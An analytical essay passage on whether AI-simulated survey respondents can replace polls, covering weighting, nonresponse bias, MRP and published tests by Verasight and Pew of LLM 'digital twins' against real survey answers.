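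Other pollsters have a financial interest in promoting simulation. YouGov owns Yabble, and the British firm Savanta now sells "Virtual Personas" that clients can question on demand. Accuracy claims from either side therefore warrant caution, and tests with public methods are better evidence. The argument that a simulation collects no new answers is true regardless of who makes it.

### The charge against polling itself

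Since the essay came out, no pollster appears to have directly answered the companion post's charges that polls already rely on simulation and harm the public sphere. Gelman's rebuttal dealt with the essayists' earlier article. Silver Bulletin defends applying models to real answers but doesn't name the essay or respond to Recht's complaint about the "Nate Silverization" of political coverage. Kennedy's Q&A links to the essay but discusses neither charge.

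The closest thing to a reply is a post Morris published in September, after a bad summer for polls. 50+1's own final average for the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin had Francesca Hong ahead by 20 points, and she lost by about 1. In New Hampshire's Democratic Senate primary, GQR, Jackson's firm, had Chris Pappas ahead by 56 points, and he won by 32. Morris doesn't think polls have become worse. The average primary poll for senator or governor between 2014 and 2024 missed the margin by 13 points, and he advises readers to expect less precision.

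Misses on this scale may do lasting damage even if they are normal. A Democratic pollster told Campaigns & Elections that when voters see a poll miss badly, they conclude that pollsters are doing something wrong and decline to take part. If so, bad polls reduce response rates and make the next polls harder to get right, which could ruin polling even without AI.

Morris accepts much of Recht's technical criticism. He writes that all polls are now models, guesses that modeling makes up at least 50% or 60% of a poll, and wants pollsters to publish the range of results that different reasonable choices would produce. But he reaches the opposite conclusion about the value of polls, and calls a well-conducted one "the only instrument we have that reports what Americans actually want" from their government. He argues that polls can represent the public when politicians can't or won't, and cites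 polls showing how few people support Trump's agenda.

This defense goes back to George Gallup. As The New York Review of Books recounts, Gallup and other early pollsters promised that politicians would no longer have to judge opinion by the size of crowds or the word of journalists. Gallup also promised "little probability of error", which Morris does not. The comparison with crowds remains a strong argument for polls, because politicians will claim to speak for the public with or without them. Without polls, politicians could more easily choose the rally or social media posts that suited them.

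But it answers only part of the essayists' complaint. Recht objects most strongly to election polls that let reporters cover politics as a sport, while Morris and Kennedy mainly defend polls about what people want and need, so both sides could be right. No official count can settle what people want. Morris's defense of polls on that subject depends on how much of a finished poll still comes from the people who answered it, and he admits that his figure of 50% or 60% is a guess.

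## Is a weighted poll already a simulation?

Morris's guess that modeling makes up at least half of a poll seems to support the most contested premise of Weatherby and Recht's essay, that polls already rely heavily on simulation. Recht linked to Morris in October as evidence that statistical models are replacing conversations with people. In the companion post, Recht had earlier described a poll's headline number as "what I think the percentage of yesses is in the population", given the sample and the pollster's beliefs. If that is right, a simulation uses the beliefs without the sample, and how much it differs from a poll depends on what the sample contributes.

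### Morris's argument

Morris's essay, published in September in his newsletter, Strength In Numbers, places every poll on a spectrum between design and modeling. At the design end, pollsters try to choose a sample that needs no adjustment. At the modeling end, they interview whoever is available, such as shoppers at a grocery store, and use statistics to make the result representative. Pollsters have adjusted their samples since Emil Hurja developed simple methods for it in the 1920s and early 1930s, but nearly all of them now rely much more on modeling because response rates have collapsed.

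Morris's examples include organizations known for careful sampling, such as Pew Research Center, which spends heavily on recruiting its panel and still weights it on a dozen variables. According to the methodology for a July 2026 survey, Pew adjusts the weights twice, first for the panel and then for the members who answered that survey, and caps the most extreme ones.

The New York Times/Siena poll used to concentrate on the design of its samples, but has recently adopted a weighting method called energy balancing. A computer looks for the weights that bring the sample's whole mix of traits as close as possible to the population's, rather than matching a list of traits and combinations chosen by the pollster. The poll should then have about the right share of, say, young rural graduates even if nobody listed that combination. One of the traits the Times uses is itself a prediction of how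 each person voted in 2024, based on everything else known about them.

To show how much such choices matter, Morris reweighted the same interviews in three ways, using his May to July 2026 polls on which party's candidate people would support for Congress. The published average had the Democrats ahead by 7.1 points. The lead grew to 7.9 points with newer figures for the size of each party, to 8.7 when independents who lean towards a party were counted as members of it, and to 9.2 with a separate target for each of five groups, from Democrats through leaners to Republicans. Strength In Numbers' *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026) explains that Pew's benchmark contains far more leaners than Morris's sample, so the five-way target increased their weight by roughly half. The lead would probably have moved further if the polls hadn't also been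 weighted by people's 2024 vote, which already fixes much of the partisan balance.

The effect was much larger in the Wisconsin primary that Francesca Hong unexpectedly lost. Morris reweighted one pollster's interviews to match the people who usually vote in August primaries, which cut the error in the margin from about 24 points to about 10. Adding a target for ideology, based on past exit polls, moved Hong's margin by about 11 points even after the weights had accounted for demographics and party.

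Other polls barely change when the weighting does. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* reports that 182 of 184 estimates changed by 1 point or less when Pew added 2024 vote to its weighting. Pew warns that other pollsters may see larger effects, since it was already weighting on party. A primary is close to the worst case for sensitivity to weighting, because all the voters belong to roughly the same party and nobody knows who will turn out. Recht's claim that modeling choices can matter more than the margin of error therefore holds for Wisconsin, but mostly doesn't apply to a Pew question on the cost of child care.

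Morris suggests replacing his guess of 50% or 60% with a measurement, by comparing a poll's error before and after weighting. In Wisconsin, weighting removed 14 of the 24 points of error, or 58%. But this percentage measures how much weighting reduced the error, which is different from how much of the result came from the people interviewed.

### A poll of two groups

Suppose a country has two equal-sized groups, and 80% of the first and 30% of the second approve of a policy. True approval is 55%. A pollster interviews 1,000 people, but the first group answers more readily, so the sample contains 600 people from the first group and 400 from the second. Of these, 480 and 120 approve, which gives a raw result of 60%. The pollster knows that the groups are equal in size, so counts each respondent from the first as 500/600 of a person and each from the second as 500/400. The 480 approvers now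 count as 400 and the 120 as 150, which gives a weighted result of 55%.

Under Morris's proposed measure, this poll counts as entirely modeling, because weighting removed the whole error. But weighting only changes how much each answer counts, and every approval in the total came from somebody who said yes. The pollster calculated the weights from the sizes of the groups, without using anyone's opinion of the policy. Energy balancing also calculates weights without using people's opinions.

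If approval in the second group then rises to 40%, true overall approval becomes 60%. In a new sample of 600 people from the first group and 400 from the second, about 480 and 160 would approve, and the weighted result would be 60%. The margin of error for the difference between two such polls is about 4 points, so chance could hide the change, but one pair of polls would detect it about seven times in ten.

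A simulator that still assumes 80% and 30% will produce an estimate of 55%, whether it generates 1,000 respondents or a million. To learn that the second group had moved by 10 points rather than 3, its makers would have to ask some of the group's members or find a record of behavior that closely tracks their opinion. This need for new data is the practical meaning of the pollsters' reply that modeling real answers differs from generating them.

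### The error that weighting can't see

So far the example has assumed that approvers and disapprovers within each group are equally willing to answer. Suppose instead that the second group's approval is again 30%, but its approvers answer half as often as its disapprovers. For every 70 disapprovers who answer, only 15 approvers do, so approval among the group's respondents is 15/85, or 17.6%. The weighted poll averages 80% and 17.6% and reports about 49%, when true approval is 55%. Both groups have their correct share of the weighted sample, so the pollster has no sign of the error. The simulator gives the correct 55% because it assumes 30% approval in the second group.

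Enns and Marshall describe an expensive probability survey that Enns ran just over two weeks before the 2020 election. After weighting, it showed Joe Biden winning the two-party vote by 20.8 points, overstating his margin by more than 16 points.

Pollsters respond by weighting on politics directly, which lets them adjust for a difference that was previously hidden. Pew did this after its panel turned out to have slightly too many Kamala Harris voters. But this depends on knowing how people voted. The Argument's *The Trump voters telling pollsters they never voted for him* concludes that Trump's unpopularity has led some of his voters to deny having supported him. If a pollster relies on their current answers, the sample will seem short of Trump voters. The pollster then gives extra weight to those who admit voting for him, who probably like him more than those who deny it. Pew and Verasight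 avoid much of this problem by recording panel members' votes soon after the election.

The two faults can also occur together. If approval in the second group rises to 40% while its approvers still answer half as often, true approval rises from 55% to 60% and the weighted poll rises from 48.8% to 52.5%. The poll is too low both times, but it moves in the right direction and shows nearly three-quarters of the change. The simulator stays at 55%, which is closer to the truth than the poll both times. Here the simulator is the better guide to how many people approve, but only the poll shows whether opinion is moving.

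That comparison assumes the simulator's makers knew the true 30%. If they had taken the figure from earlier polls with the same nonresponse, they would have used 17.6%. The simulator would then have produced the same 49% as the poll and missed the change too.

Pollsters can't remove an error they can't see, but they can show how large it might be. Morris recommends a procedure that Rebecca Andridge, Brady West and others proposed in 2019, which simulates what the true figure would be if opinion and willingness to respond were linked to different degrees. A crude version for the 49% poll would assume that the second group's approvers were anywhere from half to twice as likely to answer as its disapprovers. True approval would then be between 45% and 55%. The ordinary margin of error gives a range of about 46% to 51%, which excludes the true figure. This procedure is simulation in the engineer's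 sense discussed on Recht's blog, and it lets pollsters report a poll's uncertainty more honestly.

### Bias, variance and the margin of error

Statisticians divide error into two parts. Bias is the average miss that would remain if someone repeated the same exercise many times. Variance measures how widely the results would scatter around their own average. The two add up in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + variance

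Taking the square root gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of an error. The table applies this to the example, assuming the simulation uses equal numbers of profiles from each group and picks each answer at random with an 80% or 30% chance of a yes.

| Method and situation | Bias, in points | Typical random error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted poll of 1,000, equal willingness to answer within groups | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
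| Weighted poll of 1,000, approvers in the second group half as likely to answer | −6.2 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Simulation of 1,000, after the second group has moved to 40% | −5 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Simulation of 100,000, after the second group has moved to 40% | −5 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

The margin of error covers only variance, so a real poll's published margin is best read as a minimum. The second poll in the table would have a published margin of 2.5 points but miss by more than 6.

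A simulation's margin of error reflects only the random draw of profiles, and the firm can shrink it almost to zero by paying for more prompts, so it isn't even a minimum for the total error. The formula also gives a smaller margin when a model makes people too alike. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents portray some views as nearly universal. If a model wrongly puts support at 98%, the formula gives a margin of 0.9 points for 1,000 respondents, compared with 3.1 for an even split.

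An experiment by Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr separated the two kinds of error. They repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with three human samples and 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong*, the researchers' summary on CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), reports that the simulated samples could become surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing people's. A customer who tested such a product by running it twice would find it reliable but learn nothing about its bias.

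### Shared errors in polling averages

A polling average works because pollsters make somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on the correlation between the errors, written ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If k equally accurate polls share a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

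k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the errors in ten polls have a correlation of 0.2, the polls together are about as informative as 3.6 independent polls. If the errors in ten simulations have a correlation of 0.8, the simulations are about as informative as 1.2 independent ones. Both correlations are invented, but the real one for simulations is probably high, because they share so many sources. 50+1 cites a February 2026 paper, *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, in which every model overestimated how favorably people viewed Harris.

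Simulations can also distort an average by appearing more certain than they are. Suppose the second group has moved to 40%, and ten weighted polls of 1,000 people correctly average 60%. Adding one simulation with 50,000 respondents that still gives 55% would lower the average to 55.8% if each entry is weighted by sample size. Counting the simulation as one ordinary poll would reduce the distortion, but ten simulations from ten firms, each counted this way, would still lower the average to 57.5%, and their close agreement would look like confirmation.

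50+1 also fears a feedback loop in which simulations learn from polls and polls incorporate simulations. In the example, a firm that used the contaminated average to update its simulator would be relying partly on its own earlier assumption.

Polls share errors too. Enns and Marshall cite an analysis of surveys from the last two months before the 2020 election, which found that all 81 probability-based samples overestimated Biden's share of the vote. Independent errors would almost never all fall on the same side. The polls were probably all missing similar people, so averaging them couldn't correct the error.

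Election forecasters can use decades of results to judge how far polls can err in the same direction. As Gelman notes in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up*, forecasters in 2024 knew that close polls didn't guarantee a close result, and they included this in their estimates of uncertainty. Simulations don't have a comparable record yet, though polls don't have a good one on policy questions either.

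### MRP and mixed samples

Morris's line from design to modeling doesn't show where a poll becomes a simulation. A better test is how much the published result would change if the people interviewed gave different answers. The result changes fully with the answers in an ordinary weighted poll and not at all in a pure simulation.

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) falls between the two, and its position depends on the size of the group. In the simplest version, the estimate for one type of person is a blend of that type's own answers and the pattern among similar people. The share given to its own answers is roughly

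n / (n + σ²/τ²)

where n is the number of respondents of that type, σ² is the variance of individual answers within a type and τ² is the variance of true approval between types. Suppose the second group divides into many types whose approval typically differs from the group's 30% by 10 points. Then σ² is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and τ² is 0.1², or 0.01, which makes the ratio 21. A type with seven respondents gets 7/28, or a quarter, of its estimate from its own answers. If that type alone moves from 30% to 40%, its estimate will rise by only about 2.5 points on average. If the whole group moves, hundreds of answers will show it and the national figure will follow.

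An MRP topline therefore behaves much like a poll, while an estimate for a small group with few respondents behaves more like a prediction. Even that prediction draws on new interviews with other people. Morris's MRP system, MOSAIC, applies models of survey answers to what he calls a "synthetic population frame" (Morris 2026). The frame is a constructed table of how many people of each type live where and how they voted, but the opinions still come from a survey.

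Pollsters argued about the boundary between polling and modeling long before language models. According to StatsChat (2014), a New Zealand statistics blog, the American pollsters' association AAPOR criticized the New York Times and CBS News that year for using an opt-in survey, saying that such methods had "little grounding in theory". Gelman and David Rothschild replied on Good Authority, a political science site, that high nonresponse forces every responsible pollster to make large adjustments, and that a sharp division between probability sampling and model-based inference is naive. Gelman's *MRP Carmelo Anthony update* (2020) argues that published toplines result from human choices and that MRP estimates are just as much "hard data" as toplines are. It also quotes Nate Silver, whose objections to MRP were "almost entirely *practical* not theoretical". Defenders of polls had therefore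 conceded much of Weatherby and Recht's premise years earlier, but they did not conclude that anyone could skip the interviews.

A sample that mixes real and simulated respondents can fall almost anywhere on the line, depending on how the pollster combines them. The table compares two methods. One adds 250 simulated respondents to the 1,000 people, and the other uses the people's answers to correct the simulation, as in the survey calibration that Recht describes. The simulation uses assumed values of 80% and 30% throughout.

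| Method | Second group at 30% | Second group at 40% | At 30%, approvers half as likely to answer | At 40%, approvers half as likely to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True approval | 55% | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Weighted poll | 55% | 60% | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| Simulation corrected with interviews | 55% | 60% | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| 1,000 people plus 250 simulated respondents | 55% | 59% | 50.1% | 53% |
| Simulation alone | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

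Padding the sample with simulated respondents dilutes the interviews, so the result captures only 4 points of a 5-point change. Correcting the simulation against the interviews captures all 5, so a pollster can defend that method. But the correction depends on who answers the poll. When approvers don't answer, it lowers an accurate simulated estimate to match the poll's wrong one.

### How much of the premise survives

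A weighted poll relies on real people's answers, which make its result move when opinion does. One argument for calling it a simulation anyway is that pollsters already infer most people's opinions. At a response rate of 3%, Pew learns the views of three out of every hundred people it approaches and infers those of the other 97, so inferring all hundred, as a simulator does, sounds like a small further step. But even a perfect random sample of 1,000 leaves out nearly everyone in the country, and nobody calls it a simulation for that reason.

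Weatherby and Recht are right that generalizing from those few respondents to everyone else now rests on assumptions that pollsters can't fully check, and that two competent pollsters can get different results from the same interviews. A pollster who hides the weighting asks for the same kind of trust as Aaru does. MRP estimates for very small groups also come close to being simulations.

Ordinary polls come closest to simulation when pollsters ask how people will vote and weight the answers by how they voted last time. Suppose the electorate is split equally between people who backed each of two parties at the last election, and 95% of each group plan to stay loyal. The weights put the result at 50% before the first interview, and the interviews can only adjust it for the few who have switched. Recht suspects that pollsters could skip the interviews and still predict the winner, and in many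 elections they could. But if loyalty in one group falls from 95% to 89%, the result changes by 3 points, enough to decide a close race. Pollsters couldn't detect that change from the weights alone.

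## How closely simulated answers match real surveys

Researchers measure the error in simulated polls by putting the same questions to people and to simulated respondents. In the published comparisons, the error ranges from about 2 points on President Trump's approval rating to 30 or more on some questions about work and medical care. An error of 2 points would matter little to most users, but an error of 20 would make a simulated poll useless for most purposes.

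Most of these tests report the mean absolute error, which is the average difference, in percentage points, between the shares of simulated and real respondents who chose each answer. Because the benchmark survey has its own errors, the tests measure how well a simulation copies a survey, which is not quite the same as how well it captures opinion.

### Early tests

In an early test, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the traits of real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. They asked it to rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Its average ratings came close to people's, but its individual ratings varied less. Averages can hide this difference, because a group averages 50 whether everyone rates it 50 or half rate it 0 and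 half rate it 100. The same prompt also gave noticeably different results three months later.

Verasight began its own tests in August 2025, when Morris simulated 1,500 of its respondents. Morris checked the overall results, the results for subgroups, whether each simulated respondent gave the same answer as the real person, and how well the method worked on a question too new or obscure to be in the models' training data.

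The simulations missed Trump's approval and the vote for Congress by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. According to the excerpt FlowingData published, even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump and almost never produced a "don't know" answer, which about 3% of people gave. The error averaged about 8 points for the main demographic groups and rose to 15 for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump.

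The simulation was less accurate for individual answers than for totals. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, missed Trump's approval rating by only about 4 points, but it predicted approval for about a fifth of the people who disapproved of him. If half the sample disapproved, those errors alone would have raised his approval by about 10 points, so errors in the other direction must have offset much of the increase. On a question about limiting local zoning rules to build more homes, the simulation put the wrong side ahead.

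Verasight gains if simulations do badly, but it publishes many of its detailed results, so outsiders can check them for mistakes. Some of its choices also favored the simulation.

### Verasight's test of 16 questions

In June 2026 Morris and colleagues tried to give simulation its best chance of matching real surveys. Their system, THESEUS, used 1,000 profiles based on census data, with politics predicted from earlier interviews. Each profile also included facts about the local area, such as its median income, racial make-up and 2020 presidential vote. The team told GPT-5.4 to reason through each profile before giving a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions. They then compared the weighted totals with people's answers in ten Verasight surveys.

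GPT-5.4 had no access to those answers. But the same surveys supplied both the benchmark and the political traits in the profiles, which makes the test slightly too easy. If Verasight's respondents were too Democratic, the profiles would be too, and the comparison wouldn't show the error.

The mean absolute error was 6.6 points. It depends partly on how many options a question offers, because an error on two options gives a smaller average when four other options are included. Multiplying the error by the number of options and halving the result gives the share of simulated answers that would have to move to a different option to match the survey, which is easier to compare across questions. The table includes both measures.

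| Question | Options | Mean absolute error, in points | Answers in the wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |
| Tax cuts or social spending in the federal budget | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Likelihood of considering a new party's candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
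| Direction of the country | 4 | 7.8 | 16% |
| Single-payer health care | 5 | 6.5 | 16% |
| Higher taxes on corporations and rich families | 6 | 6.1 | 18% |
| Pardons for the January 6 attack | 3 | 5.4 | 8% |
| Tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13% |
| More parties in Congress | 3 | 5.2 | 8% |
| Whether military action in Iran is a good use of money | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Likelihood of voting in 2026 | 5 | 4.3 | 11% |
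| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 5 | 4.1 | 10% |
| Trump's job approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Vote for Congress (the "generic ballot") | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |

Morris and colleagues conclude that the method works when party loyalty mostly determines the answer. The two questions about military action support this. The simulation missed by only 4.6 points on whether the Iran operation was worth the money, a question that divides people by party. It made its largest error on how much people had heard about a strike in Venezuela, which depends on how closely they follow the news. The strike also happened after GPT-5.4's training ended, although the question itself described what had happened.

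The instructions may have caused some of the error. GPT-5.4's prompt listed DC statehood, budget tradeoffs, third-party reform and deportation as subjects that many Americans have never considered. It included an instruction that "don't know" should often be the likeliest answer to such questions from people who pay little attention to politics. Four of the five largest errors were on questions about these four subjects. As a hypothetical example, if 10% of people answered "don't know" on deportation, but the simulation put the figure at 25% and took the extra 15 points equally from support and opposition, the errors would be 15, 7.5 and 7.5 points. Their average, 10, is close to the actual 9.2. The instruction may have helped on other questions, but a better-judged prompt might have made the simulation look better.

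A second poll of people wouldn't reproduce the benchmark exactly either. To measure this, Morris and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 1,000 people from their survey data and calculated how far the samples missed on average, which they call the sampling floor. A rough version takes one formula. For a share p and a sample of n people, the average miss is about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 40% approve of Trump, 57% disapprove and 3% don't know, the average sampling errors are about 1.2, 1.2 and 0.4 points, or roughly 1 point overall. The simulation's average error of 2.1 points is about twice that. Weighting raises this floor a little, so Morris and colleagues can fairly say the simulation comes close to it on this question and on the vote for Congress, but it doesn't come close on most of the other questions.

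Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, because nearly all of the error was bias.

Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 of the 6.6 points to the step that assigned political traits to the profiles, and the other 3.0 to the language model. That division is doubtful because the 3.6 points is the average error on traits such as party and ideology, not on the 16 questions, and the weighting step later corrects the national totals for the political traits.

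### Pew's digital twins

Pew Research Center's experiment, which Smith and others published on 30 September 2026, covered many more questions and did not require guessing people's politics. Pew built a digital twin of each person who took part in three surveys of its American Trends Panel. Each twin had the person's demographic traits and their earlier answers to the questions Pew uses for its political typology, which sorts Americans into groups by their political values. Pew then asked the twins the same questions as the people, in the same order and language.

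The average error across nearly 300 questions was 12 points, according to *Pew test finds AI survey stand-ins miss public opinion by 12 points* (2026), a report by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. The error exceeded 15 points on about 28% of the questions and 40 points for some individual answers.

| Question | Group | Digital twins | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump, January 2026 | All adults | 46% | 37% |
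| Approve of Trump, April 2026 | All adults | 46% | 34% |
| Immigration officers may cover their faces | Republicans | 35% | 67% |
| Favorable view of Israel | Republicans and those who lean Republican | Over 90% | 58% |
| Billionaires are bad for the country | Democrats and those who lean Democratic | At least 80% | 45% |
| At least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | Hispanic adults | 97% | 42% |

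The approval figures show the weakness Silver worried about. Trump's approval among real adults fell 3 points between January and April, while the twins' figure didn't change. The twins matched Democrats fairly well but missed a decline among Republicans. A model would produce roughly 46% if it counted nearly everyone on the Republican side as approving of Trump and nearly everyone else as not approving.

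Verasight's error of 2.1 points on the same subject doesn't directly contradict this result. Its benchmark pooled surveys taken between May 2025 and March 2026, so its simulation only had to match a ten-month average, not detect a change. Verasight also asked for probabilities, which can represent doubtful Republicans, and weighted its profiles to match the political makeup of the benchmark surveys.

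The twins overstated Republicans' support for Israel and for American strikes against Iran, but put their approval of masked immigration officers at about half its real level. A pollster therefore couldn't correct the Republican results by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

The twins' answers also produced inaccurate estimates on newer subjects, such as data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind AI. The estimate of how many people knew about data centers was wrong. The answers also implied that nearly all Americans who had heard of them thought they were bad for home energy costs, the environment and the neighbors' quality of life. Among real respondents, the shares were between 41% and 53%. Many people who have heard of data centers presumably have no opinion about them, but the model gave the twins one.

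Recht asked which sample is right when a simulated one and a human one disagree. For the largest gaps, it is fairly clearly the human one. If 97% of Hispanic adults really were likely to follow the World Cup, Pew could have found 42% only if those people were about 45 times less likely than the rest to answer the survey. The gap on Trump's approval in January would require approvers to be only about 30% less likely to answer, which is conceivable. But Pew weights its panel by 2024 vote, which should remove much of such a difference.

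The match was especially poor for people who hadn't attended college and for those who rarely or never use the internet. These groups probably write less of the text that language models learn from. Pew recruits its panel by post, so it can reach at least some of them.

### Health care and the maternal health figures

For a study published in January 2026, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions on any subject. It put these to 2,000 adults, then had GPT-5.2 choose answers for a simulated copy of each person. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, report an average error of 14.5 points across 52 single-answer questions. The error was lowest for politics, at 12.1 points, and highest for health care, at 23.4.

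The best results again came from questions that divide people by party, including questions about the right to restrict Black Lives Matter protests (2.5 points) and interest in visiting an imaginary "Trump Land" theme park (3.8 points). The worst results included questions about whether employers respect online degrees (33 points) and people's experiences of inadequate medical care (30 points).

Verasight's detailed published tables show what an error of this size looks like. One question asked respondents how often in the last six months it had been easy to get the care, tests or treatment they needed. The last column below is an uninformed guess that gives each answer an equal share.

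| Answer | People | Simulated respondents | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 43% | 0% | 25% |
| Usually | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Sometimes | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Never | 7% | 0% | 25% |
| Average error | | 25 points | 14 points |

The simulation did much worse than the blind guess, even though it was given each person's age, income, education and politics. It also greatly exaggerated the effect of income. Among people with incomes under $50,000, 73% said care was always or usually easy to get, compared with 84% of those with incomes over $150,000. In the simulation the figures were 0% and 96%. GPT-5.2 had apparently learned that poorer Americans have more trouble getting care, which is true on average, and applied it to every one of them.

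These results make Aaru's maternal health figures harder to trust, particularly the claim that nearly 60% of respondents had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth or were close to someone who had. Verasight's simulation did worst on this kind of question, about personal experience of health. Aaru's model could also have exaggerated a small but real difference between rural respondents and everyone else, as GPT-5.2 did with income. But Verasight's errors don't prove that Aaru's figures are wrong, because Aaru uses a different system and different data.

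Aaru's figures for trusted messengers raise another doubt. Physicians and nurses were both above 50%, so the figures must have come either from separate questions or from one that allowed several answers. Morris and Leff found that GPT-5.2 handled multiple-answer questions so badly that they left those questions out of their averages. The model never chose 24 of the 77 options in them, including four that were each picked by more than 30% of people. It also sometimes chose "none of the above" along with another answer.

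### Differences between groups

Pew and Verasight seem to disagree about how simulations get groups wrong. Smith reports that Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Morris and colleagues found that THESEUS made Democrats' and Republicans' answers too similar, with both too close to an even split. Its average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but only 6.6 for the whole population, because the errors for the two parties partly canceled out.

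How the model answers probably explains part of the difference. Suppose 70% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats support a policy. If a model picks the most likely answer for each profile, it may report 100% and 0%, widening the gap from 40 points to 100. If it gives cautious probabilities instead, such as 58% and 42%, the gap shrinks to 16 points. With equal numbers in each party, both methods give the correct national total of 50%.

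Verasight's results fit this explanation. In the January test, where GPT-5.2 picked a single answer for each profile, the simulation exaggerated differences much as Pew's did. One question was about how often people unplug from all their devices for at least an hour to improve their wellbeing. Among real respondents, 39% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans said they did so at least a few times a week. The simulated figures were 31% and 5%, a much larger gap, with Democrats ahead instead of Republicans.

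The way THESEUS assigned politics may be the other part. Morris and colleagues used separate models to predict party, ideology and 2024 vote from demographic and geographic traits. A type of person, such as white women in their fifties in one part of Ohio, might divide evenly between the parties. In reality, nearly all the Republicans in that group would have voted for Trump. But if the system draws each profile's party, ideology and vote separately, only about half of the simulated Republicans will have a Trump vote, and some will be liberal. GPT-5.4 would then reasonably give many of them moderate answers, while the total number of Trump voters, and so the national result, could still be right.

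This would also explain why THESEUS didn't make Black people, young people or college graduates too evenly divided, although these groups also lean strongly one way. Morris and colleagues call this result paradoxical. Race, age and education came straight from the census records, and the models used them to predict politics, so the profiles kept those connections. Pew's twins had real people's earlier political answers, so they couldn't lose the connection in this way. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but Verasight could do so by giving each profile the complete politics of one real respondent.

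A figure in the January report seems to point the other way. When Morris and Leff compared the simulated share for each answer with the human share, they found a slope of 0.82, meaning that an answer 10 points more popular among people was on average only 8.2 points more popular in the simulation. They took this as a sign that GPT-5.2 spreads its answers too evenly when it is uncertain. But the slope is

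r × (s₁/s₂)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of shares, s₁ is the spread of the simulated shares and s₂ is the spread of the human ones. A correlation of 0.6 would give 0.82 even if the simulated shares were 1.37 times as spread out as the real ones. The detailed tables suggest that something like this happened on some questions. For example, every simulated respondent called an undergraduate degree "somewhat important" in today's job market, an answer that 43% of people gave.

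Simulations can also exaggerate the differences between groups while making the people within each group too alike. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports both stereotyping and too little individuality among five distortions found across 19 preregistered studies. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each digital twin was a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real people's, which accounts for about 4% of the variation, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no personal information.

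That is much less encouraging than Park and colleagues' agents, which matched people's answers to the General Social Survey more than two-thirds of the time. But the measures differ, and a model can often match a common answer without any information about the individual. The survey has also asked many of its questions for decades, so a language model has had far more chance to learn how people answer them.

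These tests do not cover some commercial systems, such as Electric Twin's. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, point out that most published twins rely on a few demographic facts or on interviews and surveys conducted to create them. Companies more often have loyalty-card records, customer databases and old surveys.

### Newer models and analysts' choices

The models improved a great deal between Verasight's first test and its fourth, but the simulations didn't improve steadily with them. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* tested profiles with more information, including real records of whether people had voted and their views on Trump's tariffs. It also tested GPT-5 and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The fullest version did best on the vote for Congress but worse on Trump's approval, and it remained far off on immigration.

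In June, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, were about equally accurate. Combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude barely changed the average error, which suggests that the two make many of the same mistakes. The models in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* also made the same mistakes about Harris's popularity.

Better models may still help when given better information, such as the long interviews in Park and colleagues' revised study. None of Verasight's tests used GPT-6 Astra, the model that did well in Vivalt's study of randomized trials, so they don't rule out an improvement since the spring. But even a more capable model has no direct way to measure how many people have heard of a recent event, unless it can look up a survey on that question.

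Researchers' choices can matter more than the model. In June, telling GPT-5.4 to reason about each profile before answering cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7, more than any other change the team tried. Adjusting the totals towards the model's direct estimate of national opinion also helped, especially with recent events. In a 2025 paper, Jamie Cummins studied analytic flexibility, the freedom researchers have to make different but defensible choices. Cummins created 252 versions of a simulated sample, which varied greatly in how well they matched human data. Versions that did well on one measure, such as ranking individuals correctly, often did badly on another, such as matching the spread of answers.

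This makes even a successful test hard to interpret. Morris and colleagues had human answers to the 16 questions, so they could see that step-by-step reasoning helped. To the extent that they chose their method by checking it against those answers, the error on new questions is probably a little higher than 6.6 points. A company with a question nobody has asked before can't choose its settings this way. Jahn and colleagues' study showed that it also can't rely on results just because they stay the same from one run to the next.

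## Tests on elections that had not yet happened

Most tests so far have compared simulated answers with surveys, which have errors of their own. An election provides a separate result that can be used to check both the simulation and the survey. It also has a known date, so a forecaster can commit to a prediction before the result exists.

### Memory and skill

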